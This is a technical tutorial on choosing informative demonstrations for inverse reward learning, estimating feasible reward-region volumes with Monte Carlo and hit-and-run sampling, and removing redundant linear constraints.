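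For Tasks 1 and 2, the algorithm needed only one demonstration, which started where two routes to the star had nearly equal returns. For Tasks 3 and 4, it gave two, which started near the point where the two goals offer the robot about the same return. One would not have been enough, because a learner who sees the robot walk to the star might conclude that diamonds have negative reward.

With demonstrations from random starting states, it took about 16 times as many to match the algorithm in Tasks 1 and 2, and about eight times as many in Tasks 3 and 4. Cakmak and Lopes made this comparison using both the remaining volume and how often a learner trained on the demonstrations chose the correct action. The second measure is more convincing because the algorithm selects its demonstrations to reduce the first.

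### Eighty human teachers

Cakmak and Lopes then asked whether people choose good demonstrations on their own. They recruited 80 participants online and gave each one of the four tasks, framed as teaching a robot to cross a foreign planet. Clicking on a square displayed the optimal path from there, so participants chose only where to start and could not demonstrate a bad path. Half were told only to choose the most informative paths. The other half also received guidance to show every type of terrain and to start where the alternatives were also good options.

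| Task | Unguided | Guided | Algorithm | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 | below 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 | 0.06 |

The middle columns give the average share of the cube that remained, and the p-value is for the difference between the two groups of ten people. Guidance reduced the average in every task, and the number of people who taught optimally rose from 5 of 40 to 17 of 40.

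According to the text, only the difference for Task 3 was statistically significant, but in the table only Task 2 has a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. Cakmak repeats both versions. The table is almost certainly right, because the means and standard deviations it lists for Task 2 give a t-statistic of about 2.6, close to the printed 2.59.

Most of the improvement in Task 2 seems to have come from the four of ten guided participants who found the optimal demonstration. If each of them left 0.0006 of the cube, the other six must have left about 0.5 on average to bring the group's mean to 0.30, which is as much as a single constraint leaves. The unguided average was 0.54, and an average above one half suggests that at least one person gave a demonstration that taught the learner nothing.

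Cakmak and Lopes do not report how many points they drew to get the figure of 0.0006, so its precision is unknown. With 10,000 draws, it would rest on six hits and have a relative error of about 41%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 167,000 draws, even with only three features.

### What the greedy guarantee covers

Cakmak and Lopes support the greedy algorithm with a theorem that relies on submodularity, the property that adding an item to a larger collection never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. Demonstrations have this property because each one rules out a set of weights, some of which earlier demonstrations may already have ruled out.

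*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of the Greedy Algorithm* (2020) traces the general result to Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher's 1978 work. For a submodular function that never decreases and is never negative, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best value possible with the same number of items. The share of the cube removed, 1 − p, meets these conditions because it is a coverage function. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, use the area covered by overlapping discs as their standard example of a coverage function.

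However, Cakmak and Lopes state the theorem for G = −p, the negative of the share that remains. G is never positive, and the inequality cannot hold when G is negative. If the best set of demonstrations leaves 0.001, then G is −0.001, and 63% of that is about −0.0006. The printed theorem would require the greedy set to leave no more than about 0.0006, which is less than the best possible set leaves.

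The correct version has a short proof. Suppose the best set has m demonstrations and leaves a share p*, and the greedy algorithm has so far reduced the share to p. Adding all m of the best demonstrations would bring the share down to p* or lower, so at least one of them must close at least 1/m of the gap between p and p*. The greedy algorithm picks a demonstration at least as good as that one, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/m of the gap. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 0.37.

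This guarantee is respectable for the volume removed, but it only weakly limits the volume left. If the best set removes 0.999 of the volume and leaves 0.001, the greedy set must remove at least 63% of 0.999. It may therefore leave 0.37, about 370 times as much as the best set.

The result can't be quite that bad, because the first useful demonstration always removes at least half of the cube. Starting the argument from there lowers the limit to about 0.25, which is still 250 times the best value. Extra demonstrations help more. A lemma in *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (2020) implies that, if the only constraint is on the number of demonstrations, a greedy set of n demonstrations removes at least 1 − e^(−n/m) of the volume that the best set of m removes. With five times as many demonstrations as the best set, the greedy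 set in the example would leave at most 0.008.

Greedy choices can still work well. When one demonstration is enough, as in Tasks 1 and 2, the greedy choice is the best choice by definition. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that very little volume remains, so a teacher who wants to be sure of that has to measure the volume.

### Picking the smallest of many noisy estimates

The theorem also assumes that the algorithm compares true volumes, but in practice it compares estimates and keeps the smallest. The smallest estimate is biased downward even though each estimate is unbiased on its own. Suppose 50 candidate demonstrations would all leave exactly 0.049 of the cube, and the program tests each with 1,000 fresh points. The estimates scatter around 0.049 with a standard deviation of 0.007, and the smallest of the 50 will typically be about 0.034. This understates the remaining uncertainty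 by about 30%, purely because the algorithm selected the lowest estimate.

The effect is worse when hits are rare. If ten candidates each leave 0.001 of the sampled volume, each has a 37% chance of getting no hits in 1,000 samples, and there is a 99% chance that at least one gets none. The algorithm picks that candidate and stops because its estimate of the remaining uncertainty is zero. Brown and Niekum found that the algorithm stopped after fewer demonstrations when it drew fewer samples, although ties between equally good actions can also make it stop too early.

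The zero-hit bound of 3/N also needs adjusting, because it applies to a region chosen before sampling. To cover the smallest of 50 estimates with the same confidence, the bound has to rise to ln(50/0.05)/N, or about 6.9/N.

Estimating the chosen candidate's volume again with new points removes the bias from the reported figure, although the algorithm may still have picked the wrong candidate. The 0.0006 in Task 2 is the smallest estimate across all starting squares on the map, so it is probably too low unless Cakmak and Lopes re-estimated it with new points.

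Using the same N points for every candidate ensures that when one region lies inside another, the inner region's estimate is never larger, and that the greedy guarantee holds exactly for the estimated shares. It also saves time, because a point that has failed one constraint never needs testing again. But each demonstration can only remove points. If each one halves the region, a million points fall to about a thousand after ten demonstrations and to about one after 20. The remaining points are spread uniformly over the remaining region, which is where the program needs more of them, but plain Monte Carlo can only get more by drawing from the whole cube again.

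## How does hit-and-run sampling measure much smaller regions?

Once demonstrations have ruled out most of the sampled points, a program that could generate new points from the remaining ones without leaving the feasible region would not need to sample the cube again.

Hit-and-run sampling uses a random walk. At each step, it picks a random line through the current point and jumps to a uniformly random point on the part of that line inside the region. Smith (1984), in *Efficient Monte Carlo Procedures for Generating Points Uniformly Distributed over Bounded Regions*, judged random walks potentially better than rejection (drawing points from a larger set and discarding those outside the region) when the region has many dimensions. Kook and Vempala (2026), in *Spectral Gaps of Hit-and-Run and Coordinate Hit-and-Run*, credit the walk to Smith and, independently, to Boneh and Golan in 1979.

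### One step inside the triangle

The walk has to start inside the region. A linear program, which maximises a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities, can find the centre of the largest ball that fits. Its unknowns are the centre w and the radius r, and it maximises r subject to

n·w ≥ r|n| for every constraint, and −1 + r ≤ wⱼ ≤ 1 − r for every weight,

where |n| is the length of n. In the six-cell grid, the full policy's region within the square is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.394, −1). The largest disc inside it has its centre at (−0.160, −0.840) and a radius of 0.160. (If the largest radius is 0, the region has no interior and the walk can't start.)

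Next, the program draws a random direction d, using normal random numbers as before, and calculates how far w can move along d in either direction before leaving the region. Moving a distance t along d changes n·w to n·w + t(n·d). If n·d is positive, the constraint n·w ≥ 0 requires t to be at least −(n·w)/(n·d). If n·d is negative, t can be at most that value, and if n·d is zero, the constraint sets no limit. The sides of the cube limit t in the same way. The largest lower limit and the smallest upper limit on t give the two points where the line through w along d leaves the region.

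For example, the program might be at the point (−0.1, −0.6) and draw the direction (1, 0), along the first axis. If the point moves right, it reaches the limit w0 ≤ 0 after 0.1. If it moves left, 2.539·w0 − w1 starts at 0.346 and falls by 2.539 per unit, so it reaches zero after 0.136. The sides of the square are further away, so the white weight w0 can range from −0.236 to 0. If the random number generator gives 0.8, the point lands eight tenths of the way from −0.236 to 0, at (−0.047, −0.6). Because the program only picks points within this range, it never has to reject a step, however small the region is.

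If the bounding set is a ball, only the outer limits change, and the program finds them by solving a quadratic equation.

A common variant, coordinate hit-and-run, uses only lines parallel to the axes, like the one in this example. Each step takes less computation because n·d is then a single entry of n instead of a sum over all k features. Kook and Vempala's bound on the number of steps is k times larger for this variant, which roughly cancels the reduction in computation per step.

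### Why the points end up uniform

Suppose the walk is at x. Its probability density of landing at another point y is

2 / (S · ℓ · |x − y|ᵏ⁻¹),

where S is the surface area of the unit sphere and ℓ is the length of the line through x and y inside the region. The factor 1/ℓ comes from the uniform jump along the line. The power of |x − y| appears because random directions fan out with distance, and the 2 because opposite directions give the same line.

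Exchanging x and y leaves this expression unchanged. So if the points already cover the region uniformly, as many jump from near x to near y as from near y to near x, and the coverage stays uniform. Because the region is convex, the walk can also move from any interior point to any other in a single step. The uniform distribution is therefore the only stable one, and the walk approaches it from any starting point.

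The feasible region is always convex when it is defined by half-spaces, but it can be non-convex under Lazzati and Metelli's stricter definition of which rewards fit a demonstration. A line may then cross the region in several separate pieces, and a walk could stay in one part for a long time before reaching another.

### Long, thin regions

The number of steps the walk needs to reach a point nearly independent of its starting point depends on the region's shape. Kook and Vempala give a cylinder of radius 1 and length 2R as an example of a slow case. In k dimensions, most of the cylinder's volume lies within about 1/k of the curved wall, so a random line through a typical point leaves the cylinder after a distance of about 1/√k. Only a fraction of about 1/√k of that distance runs along the axis, so each step moves the point roughly 1/k lengthwise. Moving a distance R in random steps of this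 size takes about k²R² steps. With eight features and R = 10, each nearly independent point takes about 6,400 steps.

Thin regions are common in reward learning because good demonstrations produce them. Suppose several layouts of the grid had shown that grey is between 2.5 and 2.6 times as bad as white. The region is then a sliver with its tip at the origin. A walk that alternates between the two axes can change each weight by at most 4% while the other stays fixed. A typical sweep over both axes changes the overall size of the weights by 1.6%, and halving them takes about 1,900 sweeps. Random directions work better, since about one in 240 falls within the sliver's angle and allows a long jump. With more features, a region can be narrow in many directions at once, and a random direction is then very unlikely to allow a long jump.

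The remedy is a change of coordinates called rounding. The program estimates the mean and covariance of the points, then shifts and stretches the space until their spread is about the same in every direction. The full policy's triangle needs little rounding because its spread is only 3.1 times as large in the longest direction as in the shortest. The sliver needs much more, but a linear map can turn it into exactly the full policy's triangle.

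The program needs good samples to find the coordinates that would give it good samples. *Near-Optimal Oracle Bounds for Isotropic Rounding* (Liu, Stepin and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem with an algorithm that starts from a rough covariance estimate based on a few points. The algorithm doubles lengths along the directions in which the estimated variance is small, samples again in the new coordinates, and repeats. Each round reduces the computation needed per point, so the next round can use more points.

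Unlike rescaling a feature, rounding doesn't change the volume fraction, because it applies the same map to the region and the cube, which multiplies both volumes by the same factor.

Proofs supporting this practice appeared only in 2026. Lovász and Vempala had proved in 2004 that about k²R² steps are enough if the region contains a ball of radius 1 and fits inside one of radius R. For rounded regions, this is about k³ steps. In August 2026, *Hit-and-Run Mixes as Fast as the Ball Walk* (Zhang, 2026) reduced this to about k² for a walk whose starting distribution is already reasonably close to uniform. In the same month, Kook and Vempala replaced the R² factor with log k times the largest variance in any direction.

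Bizeul, Klartag and Lehec (2026) made the log k unnecessary in *Presenting a proof of the Kannan-Lovász-Simonovits conjecture*, and they credit ChatGPT with most of the proofs. The conjecture implies that a convex region with moderate variance in every direction has no narrow bottleneck that could trap a walk. Using the variance instead of R matters for reward regions because they have sharp corners. Bizeul and colleagues point out that a rounded simplex has variance 1 in every direction but a squared diameter of order k², since its corners are far away but contain very little volume.

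None of these results tells a programmer how long to run a particular walk, because the bounds leave out constant factors.

### From points to a volume

To estimate the feasible region's volume, the program needs a larger region of known volume to compare it with. Points sampled only from the feasible region all satisfy the constraints, so the share of hits is 1 whether the region fills half the cube or a billionth of it.

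The solution is to build a chain of nested regions. Let K₀ be the cube and let Kᵢ be what remains after i constraints. With m constraints,

vol(K_m)/vol(K₀) = [vol(K₁)/vol(K₀)] × [vol(K₂)/vol(K₁)] × … × [vol(K_m)/vol(K_{m−1})].

Every intermediate volume cancels when the ratios are multiplied. To estimate each ratio, the program runs hit-and-run in the larger region and calculates the share of sampled points that also satisfy the next constraint. *Zeroth-order Logconcave Sampling* (2025) calls this approach multi-phase Monte Carlo.

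In the grid, the full policy's region takes three stages, the second of which ends at the region left by the bottom-row trajectory.

| Constraint added | Area before | Area after | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| w0 ≤ 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| w1 ≤ w0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| w1 ≤ 2.539·w0 | 0.5 | 0.197 | 0.394 |

The product is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.394 = 0.049, the share found earlier by geometry.

For a region this large, splitting the estimate into stages helps little. A thousand plain draws give an error of 14%, and a thousand independent draws divided equally among the three stages give 13%. The first ratio is exactly one half by symmetry, so all the draws can go to the other two stages, which lowers the error to 9.5%. Going straight from a share of 0.5 to 0.049 would give 9.6%, so the middle stage adds almost nothing here.

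### Thirty halvings

The method is useful when the region is tiny, such as one that fills 2⁻³⁰ of the starting volume. Thirty stages that each keep half the volume reach this region. With N draws, each stage has a squared relative error of 1/N. If the stages use independent draws, these squared errors approximately add up, for a total of 30/N. A relative error of 10% requires this total to equal 0.01, which means 3,000 draws per stage and 90,000 in all. Plain Monte Carlo needs about 10¹¹ draws for the same accuracy.

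With m halvings and a target error of ε, the staged method takes about m²/ε² draws and plain sampling takes about 2ᵐ/ε², so the staged method needs fewer draws from the fifth halving on. The total is lowest when each stage keeps about one fifth of the volume rather than half, which would reduce the 90,000 draws to about 67,000.

The stages can keep different shares of the volume. In the earlier example, demonstrations revealed the signs and the ranking of eight weights. The eight sign constraints each keep half of the remaining volume, and the seven ranking constraints keep 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/8. Getting the error down to 10% then takes about 54,000 independent draws, compared with about a billion for plain Monte Carlo.

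If a single constraint removes nearly all of the remaining region, its stage will have hardly any hits. The program can then tighten the constraint gradually, replacing n·w ≥ 0 with n·w ≥ −c and lowering c to zero in steps.

At each new stage, the walk can start from the points that satisfy the next constraint and restore their number.

### Working outwards from a ball

The chain can also begin inside the region. *A Random Polynomial Time Algorithm for Approximating the Volume of Convex Bodies* (Dyer, Frieze and Kannan, 1991) starts from a ball of known volume within the region and enlarges it in steps. At each step, it uses only the part of the ball that lies inside the region. If every step multiplies the radius by 2^(1/k), each part has at most twice the volume of the one before, because shrinking the larger part towards the ball's centre by the same factor halves its volume and places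 it entirely inside the smaller one.

The largest disc that fits in the full policy's triangle has an area of 0.080 and covers 41% of the triangle, so one stage is enough. The program draws points in the triangle, finds the share that lands in the disc, and divides 0.080 by that share. A thousand independent draws give an error of 3.8%, much lower than with any method that starts from the square.

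The advantage of using balls disappears as the number of features grows. With 20 features whose signs are known, the region is a smaller cube, and its largest ball fills only one part in 40 million of it. Reaching the corners takes about 43 enlargements, which require up to 190,000 independent draws for an error of 10%. Adding the 20 sign constraints one at a time takes 40,000 draws. However, with balls, every stage is guaranteed to keep at least half the volume, whatever the demonstrations were, while the number of draws needed with constraints depends on how much each one cuts.

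Later algorithms replace the balls with a weight that fades gradually with distance from the centre c, proportional to exp(−t|w − c|²/2). At first t is large and nearly all the weight lies in the inner ball, so the program can calculate the total weight. It then lowers t in steps until the weight is almost flat and the total is the volume. As before, the program estimates the ratio of one total to the next by averaging over sampled points. Cousins and Vempala introduced this method, called Gaussian cooling, in 2015. As *Faster logconcave sampling from a cold start in high dimension* (2025) explains, each distribution in the sequence is a good starting point for the next.

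### How many steps is one independent draw worth?

Hit-and-run points are not independent, because each one starts from the last. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would give the same precision. For N points it is

N / (1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)),

where ρₜ is the correlation between values t steps apart.

The effective sample size can be calculated exactly for the full policy's triangle if the walk alternates between the two axes. Let v = −w1. Given v, the white weight is uniform between −0.394v and 0. Given that weight, the new v is uniform between a lower limit set by the constraint and 1. Over both moves, the new v averages ½ + v/4, so the correlation is ¼ after one sweep, 1/16 after two, and so on. The denominator in the effective sample size formula, one plus twice the sum of these correlations, is 5/3. For estimating the mean of w1, 1,000 sweeps are therefore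 as precise as 600 independent draws.

The effective sample size depends on the quantity being estimated. Estimating a volume requires checking whether each sampled point satisfies the next constraint, and this yes-or-no value can change much more slowly than an individual weight. A program should compute the effective sample size for that value in each stage.

Because successive points in the walk are correlated, the 30 halvings take many more steps than they would independent draws. If there are k = 30 features and the walk needs k² = 900 steps to produce one independent point, then 90,000 independent draws take 81 million steps. This assumes that the constant multiplying k² is 1, but the true constant could be much larger or smaller. Under this assumption, the walk still takes about 1,300 times fewer steps than plain Monte Carlo takes draws, and each step takes at most a few times as much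 computation as a draw.

The standard diagnostic is to start several walks far apart and compare them. If their averages differ by more than the variation within each walk can explain, the walks haven't run long enough. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have, because all of them may have missed the same narrow corner. Repeating the whole volume estimate ten times from new starting points gives a useful error bar, but every repeat may also miss that corner.

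Reward regions also allow an exact check on the samples. Shrinking a cone inside a cube by a factor s gives the same cone inside a smaller cube, with sᵏ times the volume. The probability that every weight of a uniform point is below s in absolute value is therefore sᵏ, whatever the demonstrations were. With eight features, the largest absolute weight should exceed 0.9 in 57% of the samples, so a result of 40% would mean the walk hasn't converged.

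Since the size of the weights is independent of their direction, the program can redraw the size at any time. It picks a uniform random number u between 0 and 1 and rescales w so that its largest absolute weight is u^(1/k). In the sliver between 2.5 and 2.6, one redraw replaces the 1,900 sweeps, because the sliver's long axis points towards the origin. Redrawing the size doesn't help if the set of directions is itself long and thin, so rounding is still necessary for shapes such as a flat fan in three dimensions.

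A program can also test itself on a region whose volume is already known, such as the one left by the eight-feature ranking.

### What is provably hard, and what isn't

Computing exact volumes is intractable in general. *On the Complexity of Computing the Volume of a Polyhedron* (Dyer and Frieze, 1988) shows that computing the volume from a list of faces is as hard as computing the permanent of a matrix, a standard #P-hard problem. Starting from a list of corners is no easier. The difficulty comes from the number of dimensions, since for any fixed number of features the time grows only polynomially with the number of constraints (*Volume*, an online survey of polytope problems).

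Approximating the volume is also difficult for an algorithm that makes no random choices. Bárány and Füredi (1987), in *Computing the Volume is Difficult*, considered deterministic algorithms that learn about a region only by querying an oracle about individual points. They proved that for any such algorithm that runs in polynomial time, there is a d-dimensional region for which its upper and lower bounds on the volume differ by a factor of at least (cd/log d)ᵈ, where c is a constant.

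Their proof runs the algorithm on a ball and records the points it queries. Moving those points to the surface and joining them gives a polytope inside the ball. The planes that touch the ball at the same points enclose a second polytope around it. The algorithm would receive the same answers for both polytopes as for the ball, so it must give the same bounds for all three. But in high dimensions, a polytope inside the ball with only polynomially many corners fills a tiny fraction of it, so the volumes of the two polytopes differ enormously. An algorithm that chooses its queries at random avoids this problem, because nobody can construct the polytopes before knowing the queries.

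The theorem doesn't settle the question for reward weights, because demonstrations provide an explicit list of inequalities, which contains much more information than an oracle's answers. *Deterministic Volume Estimation of Truncated Hypercubes* (2026) covers deterministic estimates for cubes with parts cut away, and a feasible region inside the cube [−1, 1]ᵏ has this form.

Dyer and colleagues proved that a randomised algorithm can estimate the volume to within any relative error ε, with high probability, in time polynomial in the dimension and 1/ε, but their running time was still impractical. Kook and Vempala put the exponent of the dimension at 23, while Lovász and Vempala (2003) put it at about 26 in *Simulated Annealing in Convex Bodies and an O∗(n⁴) Volume Algorithm*. By 2003, other researchers had reduced the exponent to 5, and Lovász and Vempala reduced it to 4.

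Gaussian cooling reduced the number of questions to about k³/ε², but only for regions that are already fairly round. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues proved that a program can round any convex region with about k³ questions, so about k³/ε² questions now suffice for any convex region. They also proved that no algorithm can round every region with substantially fewer. The best lower bound for estimating the volume itself is about k², and *A Nearly Quadratic Lower Bound for Linear Optimization over Convex Bodies* (2026) establishes a similar bound for drawing uniform points. A faster method that avoids full rounding may therefore still exist.

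Zhang (2026), in *Improved Upper and Lower Bounds for Quantum Convex-Body Volume Estimation*, gives a quantum algorithm that would need fewer queries, about k^2.5 + k^1.5/ε.

All these totals leave out logarithmic factors, and the narrowness of the region affects the amount of computation only through those factors. Making a region a thousand times smaller multiplies the computation needed for plain Monte Carlo by a thousand, but has only a modest effect on these algorithms.

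### Hit-and-run on reward weights

Researchers have been slower to apply these methods to rewards than the theory might suggest. Brown and Niekum mention hit-and-run as a possible replacement for plain Monte Carlo in Cakmak and Lopes's teaching algorithm, but they didn't test it. They objected that the region needs an interior and that long walks take a lot of computing time, and they chose to avoid measuring volumes altogether.

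Plain sampling was slow in Brown and Niekum's tests, however. On grid worlds with eight features, increasing the number of points from 100,000 to ten million raised the average running time from about nine minutes to nearly three hours. Hit-and-run might have been faster, depending on how thin the regions were, but they did not measure this.

Bayesian IRL often explores possible rewards with a random walk similar to hit-and-run. This walk spends more time on rewards that explain the demonstrations well. Brown and Niekum show that if demonstrators never make mistakes, only rewards that make every demonstrated action optimal have nonzero posterior probability. With a uniform prior, the walk then covers those rewards evenly, as hit-and-run covers the feasible region. Neither walk directly gives the volume fraction, which Bayesian statisticians call the evidence (the probability of the observations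 averaged over the prior). Estimating it takes an additional calculation, such as the chain of ratios.

Hit-and-run would fit easily into Cakmak and Lopes's greedy teacher. The teacher would keep a set of points spread over the current region and, for each candidate demonstration, count how many points are consistent with it. These counts are enough to rank the candidates because they all start from the same region. The teacher would need the product of ratios only to decide when to stop. After choosing a demonstration, it would run the walk from the remaining points until it had a full set again. To correct the bias from choosing the lowest estimate, it could remeasure the fraction of the old region consistent with the chosen demonstration, using new points that the walk generates from the old region without returning to the cube.

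## Which constraints can be dropped without changing the region?

A constraint is redundant if removing it leaves the feasible region unchanged. Most constraints are usually redundant, yet every step of hit-and-run finds where a line crosses each one. In the six-cell grid, the full policy gives fifteen inequalities, but they leave a wedge with only two edges, so a program could delete the thirteen redundant ones.

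The number of constraints grows with the number of states and actions, but the number of faces depends on how many different trade-offs the environment contains. In the grid, twelve of the fifteen inequalities reduce to w0 ≤ 0. Easy decisions also add little, because a demonstrator who takes two extra steps to avoid grey will also avoid it when doing so requires no extra steps. The constraint from the top-right cell therefore makes the one from the bottom-middle cell unnecessary.

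With two features, a cone has at most two faces, so no more than two constraints are needed, however large the grid is. With three or more features, the number of faces has no such limit. Still, a 9 × 9 grid with four moves gives about 240 comparisons, which is a lot for the eight weights in Brown and Niekum's experiments.

### Removing zeros and duplicates

Brown and Niekum first scale each normal vector n to length 1, which makes duplicate constraints easy to recognise. Scaling doesn't change the region, because n·w ≥ 0 and 5n·w ≥ 0 allow the same weights. They also discard zero vectors, which rule out no weights.

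The matrix formula for the grid compares all four actions in all six cells, which gives 24 rows. Nine of them are zero: four from the terminal cell, where the action makes no difference, and five from comparing the demonstrator's action with itself. The twelve white constraints have lengths between 0.656 and 3.095, and after scaling they all become (−1, 0). Deleting eleven copies leaves four constraints, written here with their original coefficients:

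- −w0 ≥ 0
- 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0
- w0 − w1 ≥ 0
- 0.1·w0 − w1 ≥ 0

### Trying to violate each constraint

A linear program can test each of these constraints by searching for weights that violate it but satisfy all the others. To test n·w ≥ 0, it minimises n·w subject to the remaining constraints. If the minimum is negative, the constraint excludes weights that the others allow.

For a cone, the minimum is either zero or minus infinity. The zero vector satisfies every constraint and gives n·w = 0. If some other permitted w gives −0.1, then 10w gives −1, 1,000w gives −100, and so on without limit. The solver then reports that the problem is unbounded instead of returning a number. Fukuda (2004), in *Is there any efficient algorithm to remove redundant inequalities from a system*, avoids this by allowing the tested constraint to be violated by at most 1, which here means adding the bound n·w ≥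 −1. The minimum is then 0 if the constraint is redundant and −1 if it isn't.

The program has to delete each redundant constraint before testing the next. If it instead tested all fifteen original inequalities against the complete list and deleted the redundant ones together at the end, it would delete all twelve white constraints, because each would look redundant given the other eleven. It would also delete w0 − w1 ≥ 0 and 0.1·w0 − w1 ≥ 0, whose redundancy depends on the white constraints. Only 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0 would remain, and the region's share of the disc would rise from 0.060 to 0.5.

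Removing exact copies beforehand prevents this error only if the region has an interior. Suppose the demonstrations had shown that grey and white are equally good, so that w0 = w1. The constraints w0 ≤ 0 and w1 ≤ 0 would then be equivalent, even though their normals are perpendicular. Avis and Jordan (2024), in *Parallel Redundancy Removal in lrslib with Application to Projections*, give a similar example, in which two processors working separately would each delete one of two equivalent constraints. Their algorithm first finds any hidden equations and uses them to eliminate variables. Equivalent constraints are then exact copies, and once the duplicates are removed, the processors can safely test the rest in parallel.

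### Certificates and witnesses

There is a second way to describe redundancy, which makes the result easy to check. A constraint is redundant exactly when its normal is a non-negative combination of the others:

n = λ₁n₁ + λ₂n₂ + …, with every λ ≥ 0.

If n is a non-negative combination of the other constraints' normal vectors, n·w is a sum of non-negative terms whenever those constraints hold, so it can't be negative. Conversely, if there is no such combination, then by Farkas' lemma some w satisfies all the other constraints but violates n·w ≥ 0.

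In the grid, the bottom-row trajectory's constraint is redundant once the full policy is known because

w0 − w1 = (2.539·w0 − w1) + 1.539·(−w0).

Anyone can check the equation by adding up the coefficients, without having to trust the solver.

| Constraint | Minimum | Certificate or witness |
|---|---|---|
| −w0 ≥ 0 | −1 | violated by (1, 0) |
| 2.539·w0 − w1 ≥ 0 | −1 | violated by (−0.65, −0.65) |
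| w0 − w1 ≥ 0 | 0 | (2.539·w0 − w1) + 1.539·(−w0) |
| 0.1·w0 − w1 ≥ 0 | 0 | (2.539·w0 − w1) + 2.439·(−w0) |

Each witness is a reward that only the tested constraint rules out. Under (1, 0), white cells are rewarding, so the agent would never go home. Under (−0.65, −0.65), grey cells are no worse than white ones, so the agent would take the short route through the grey cells.

Fukuda, Gärtner and Szedlák (2014) prove in *Combinatorial Redundancy Detection* that the signs of the coefficients alone are enough to certify that a constraint is redundant. For every redundant constraint, a solver can reach an equation that expresses it in terms of the others with no negative coefficients.

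Whether a constraint is redundant depends on the rest of the list. The constraint w0 − w1 ≥ 0 defines one of the two edges of the bottom-row trajectory's wedge, and it becomes redundant only when the top-right cell's constraint is added. Further demonstrations can't make it necessary again, because the two constraints that imply it remain on the list. But if the teacher withdraws the top-right demonstration as a mistake, the deleted constraint is needed again, so it's worth keeping a copy of the original list.

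### A faster method

For m constraints, this procedure solves m linear programs, each with up to m − 1 other constraints. Clarkson's 1994 algorithm also solves m programs, but each has at most s other constraints, where s is the number of necessary constraints.

Clarkson's algorithm keeps a list of constraints already known to be necessary and uses a linear program to test each new constraint against only that list. If the list implies the new constraint, the algorithm discards it. Otherwise, the linear program returns a witness, which is a point that satisfies the list but violates the new constraint. The new constraint may still be redundant, because constraints not yet on the list might imply it. The algorithm therefore follows a line from a point inside the region to the witness and adds the first constraint that the line crosses. Fukuda and Szedlák (2016) prove in *Redundancies in Linear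 Systems with two Variables per Inequality* that this constraint always defines a new face. It can't already be on the list, because every point on the line up to the witness satisfies the listed constraints.

In the grid, the line can start from the centre of the largest disc in the triangle, (−0.16, −0.84). If the algorithm first tests the bottom-middle cell's constraint, w0 − w1 ≥ 0, the list is empty and the witness might be (−1, 0). The line to the witness crosses the boundary of the top-right cell's constraint, w1 = 2.539·w0, after 15% of its length and the boundary of the tested constraint, w1 = w0, after 40%. The algorithm therefore adds the top-right cell's constraint to the list. After the next program, it adds w0 ≤ 0, and after two more it discards the remaining constraints.

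Avis and Jordan point out that Clarkson's description overlooks ties, which can put an unnecessary constraint on the list. Ties occur easily in a reward cone because all the planes pass through the origin, so a line through the origin crosses them all at once. Fukuda and Szedlák prevent ties by moving the starting point slightly.

Clarkson's method saves the most time over the standard method when most constraints are redundant. In one of Avis and Jordan's tests, only 261 of 40,000 inequalities were necessary. On one processor, the standard method took 2,814 seconds and Clarkson's took 83. Even on 160 processors, the standard method took 145 seconds. When 3,444 of 3,447 inequalities were necessary, the standard method took 203 seconds on one processor and Clarkson's took 165.

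With only a few features, a program can often find redundant constraints without solving linear programs. Fukuda suggests choosing a few constraints, computing the corners and edges of the region they leave, and discarding any other constraint that all those corners and edges satisfy. The full policy's wedge has edges along (0, −1) and (−1, −2.539). The value of w0 − w1 is 1 at the first point and 1.539 at the second, so it is positive throughout the wedge and the constraint is redundant.

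### Nearly parallel constraints

Because of rounding in the computed expected feature counts, duplicate constraints rarely match exactly, so programs need a tolerance. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider et al., 2021) treats two normals as duplicates if their cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, is below 0.0001, or an angle of about 0.8°. It keeps one of the two arbitrarily.

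Deleting one of two nearly parallel constraints is harmless in a wide region but can matter in a narrow one. Suppose demonstrations in several layouts showed that grey is at least 2.5 times, at least 2.6 times and at most 2.7 times as bad as white. The normals of the two lower limits are 0.76° apart, so the program would delete one of them. If it deleted the limit of 2.6, the remaining region would cover about twice as much of the disc as it should. Deleting a constraint can only enlarge the region, so this error always overstates the uncertainty.

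It's safer to remove only near-exact copies and leave the rest to the linear program. Limiting the weights to the cube, instead of adding the bound of −1, makes the minimum measure how far the region would extend past the constraint's plane if that constraint were dropped. Since n has length 1, a minimum of −0.00001 means a distance of 0.00001, which is small enough to treat as zero. However, these small errors can add up. In a series of nearly parallel constraints, the procedure might delete the tightest because of the next one, then delete that one because of the one after it, and so on.

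Exact arithmetic avoids rounding. In the grid, 2.539 is exactly 2,539/1,000, because the discount factor is 9/10 and every move succeeds. Avis and Jordan used exact arithmetic for all their timings. Fukuda, in *Polyhedral computation FAQ*, warns that the floating-point version of one widely used program is much faster than the exact version but may give a wrong answer. Exact arithmetic doesn't help if the feature counts are estimates from simulated trajectories.

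### What a shorter list changes

Dropping redundant constraints mainly makes the estimate faster. In plain Monte Carlo, a point must pass two tests instead of fifteen to count as a hit in the full policy's wedge. Hit-and-run similarly checks fewer constraints at every step, and it can also ignore redundant sides of the bounding set. Only one side of the square, w1 = −1, touches the full policy's triangle, so three constraints can replace nineteen.

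Dropping a redundant constraint doesn't change the volume. With the same random points, plain Monte Carlo also returns the same estimate, because the same points fall inside the region.

A redundant constraint can still serve as an intermediate stage in the chain of ratios, as w1 ≤ w0 did in the grid. This helps most when the last constraint would otherwise remove nearly all the volume in one step.

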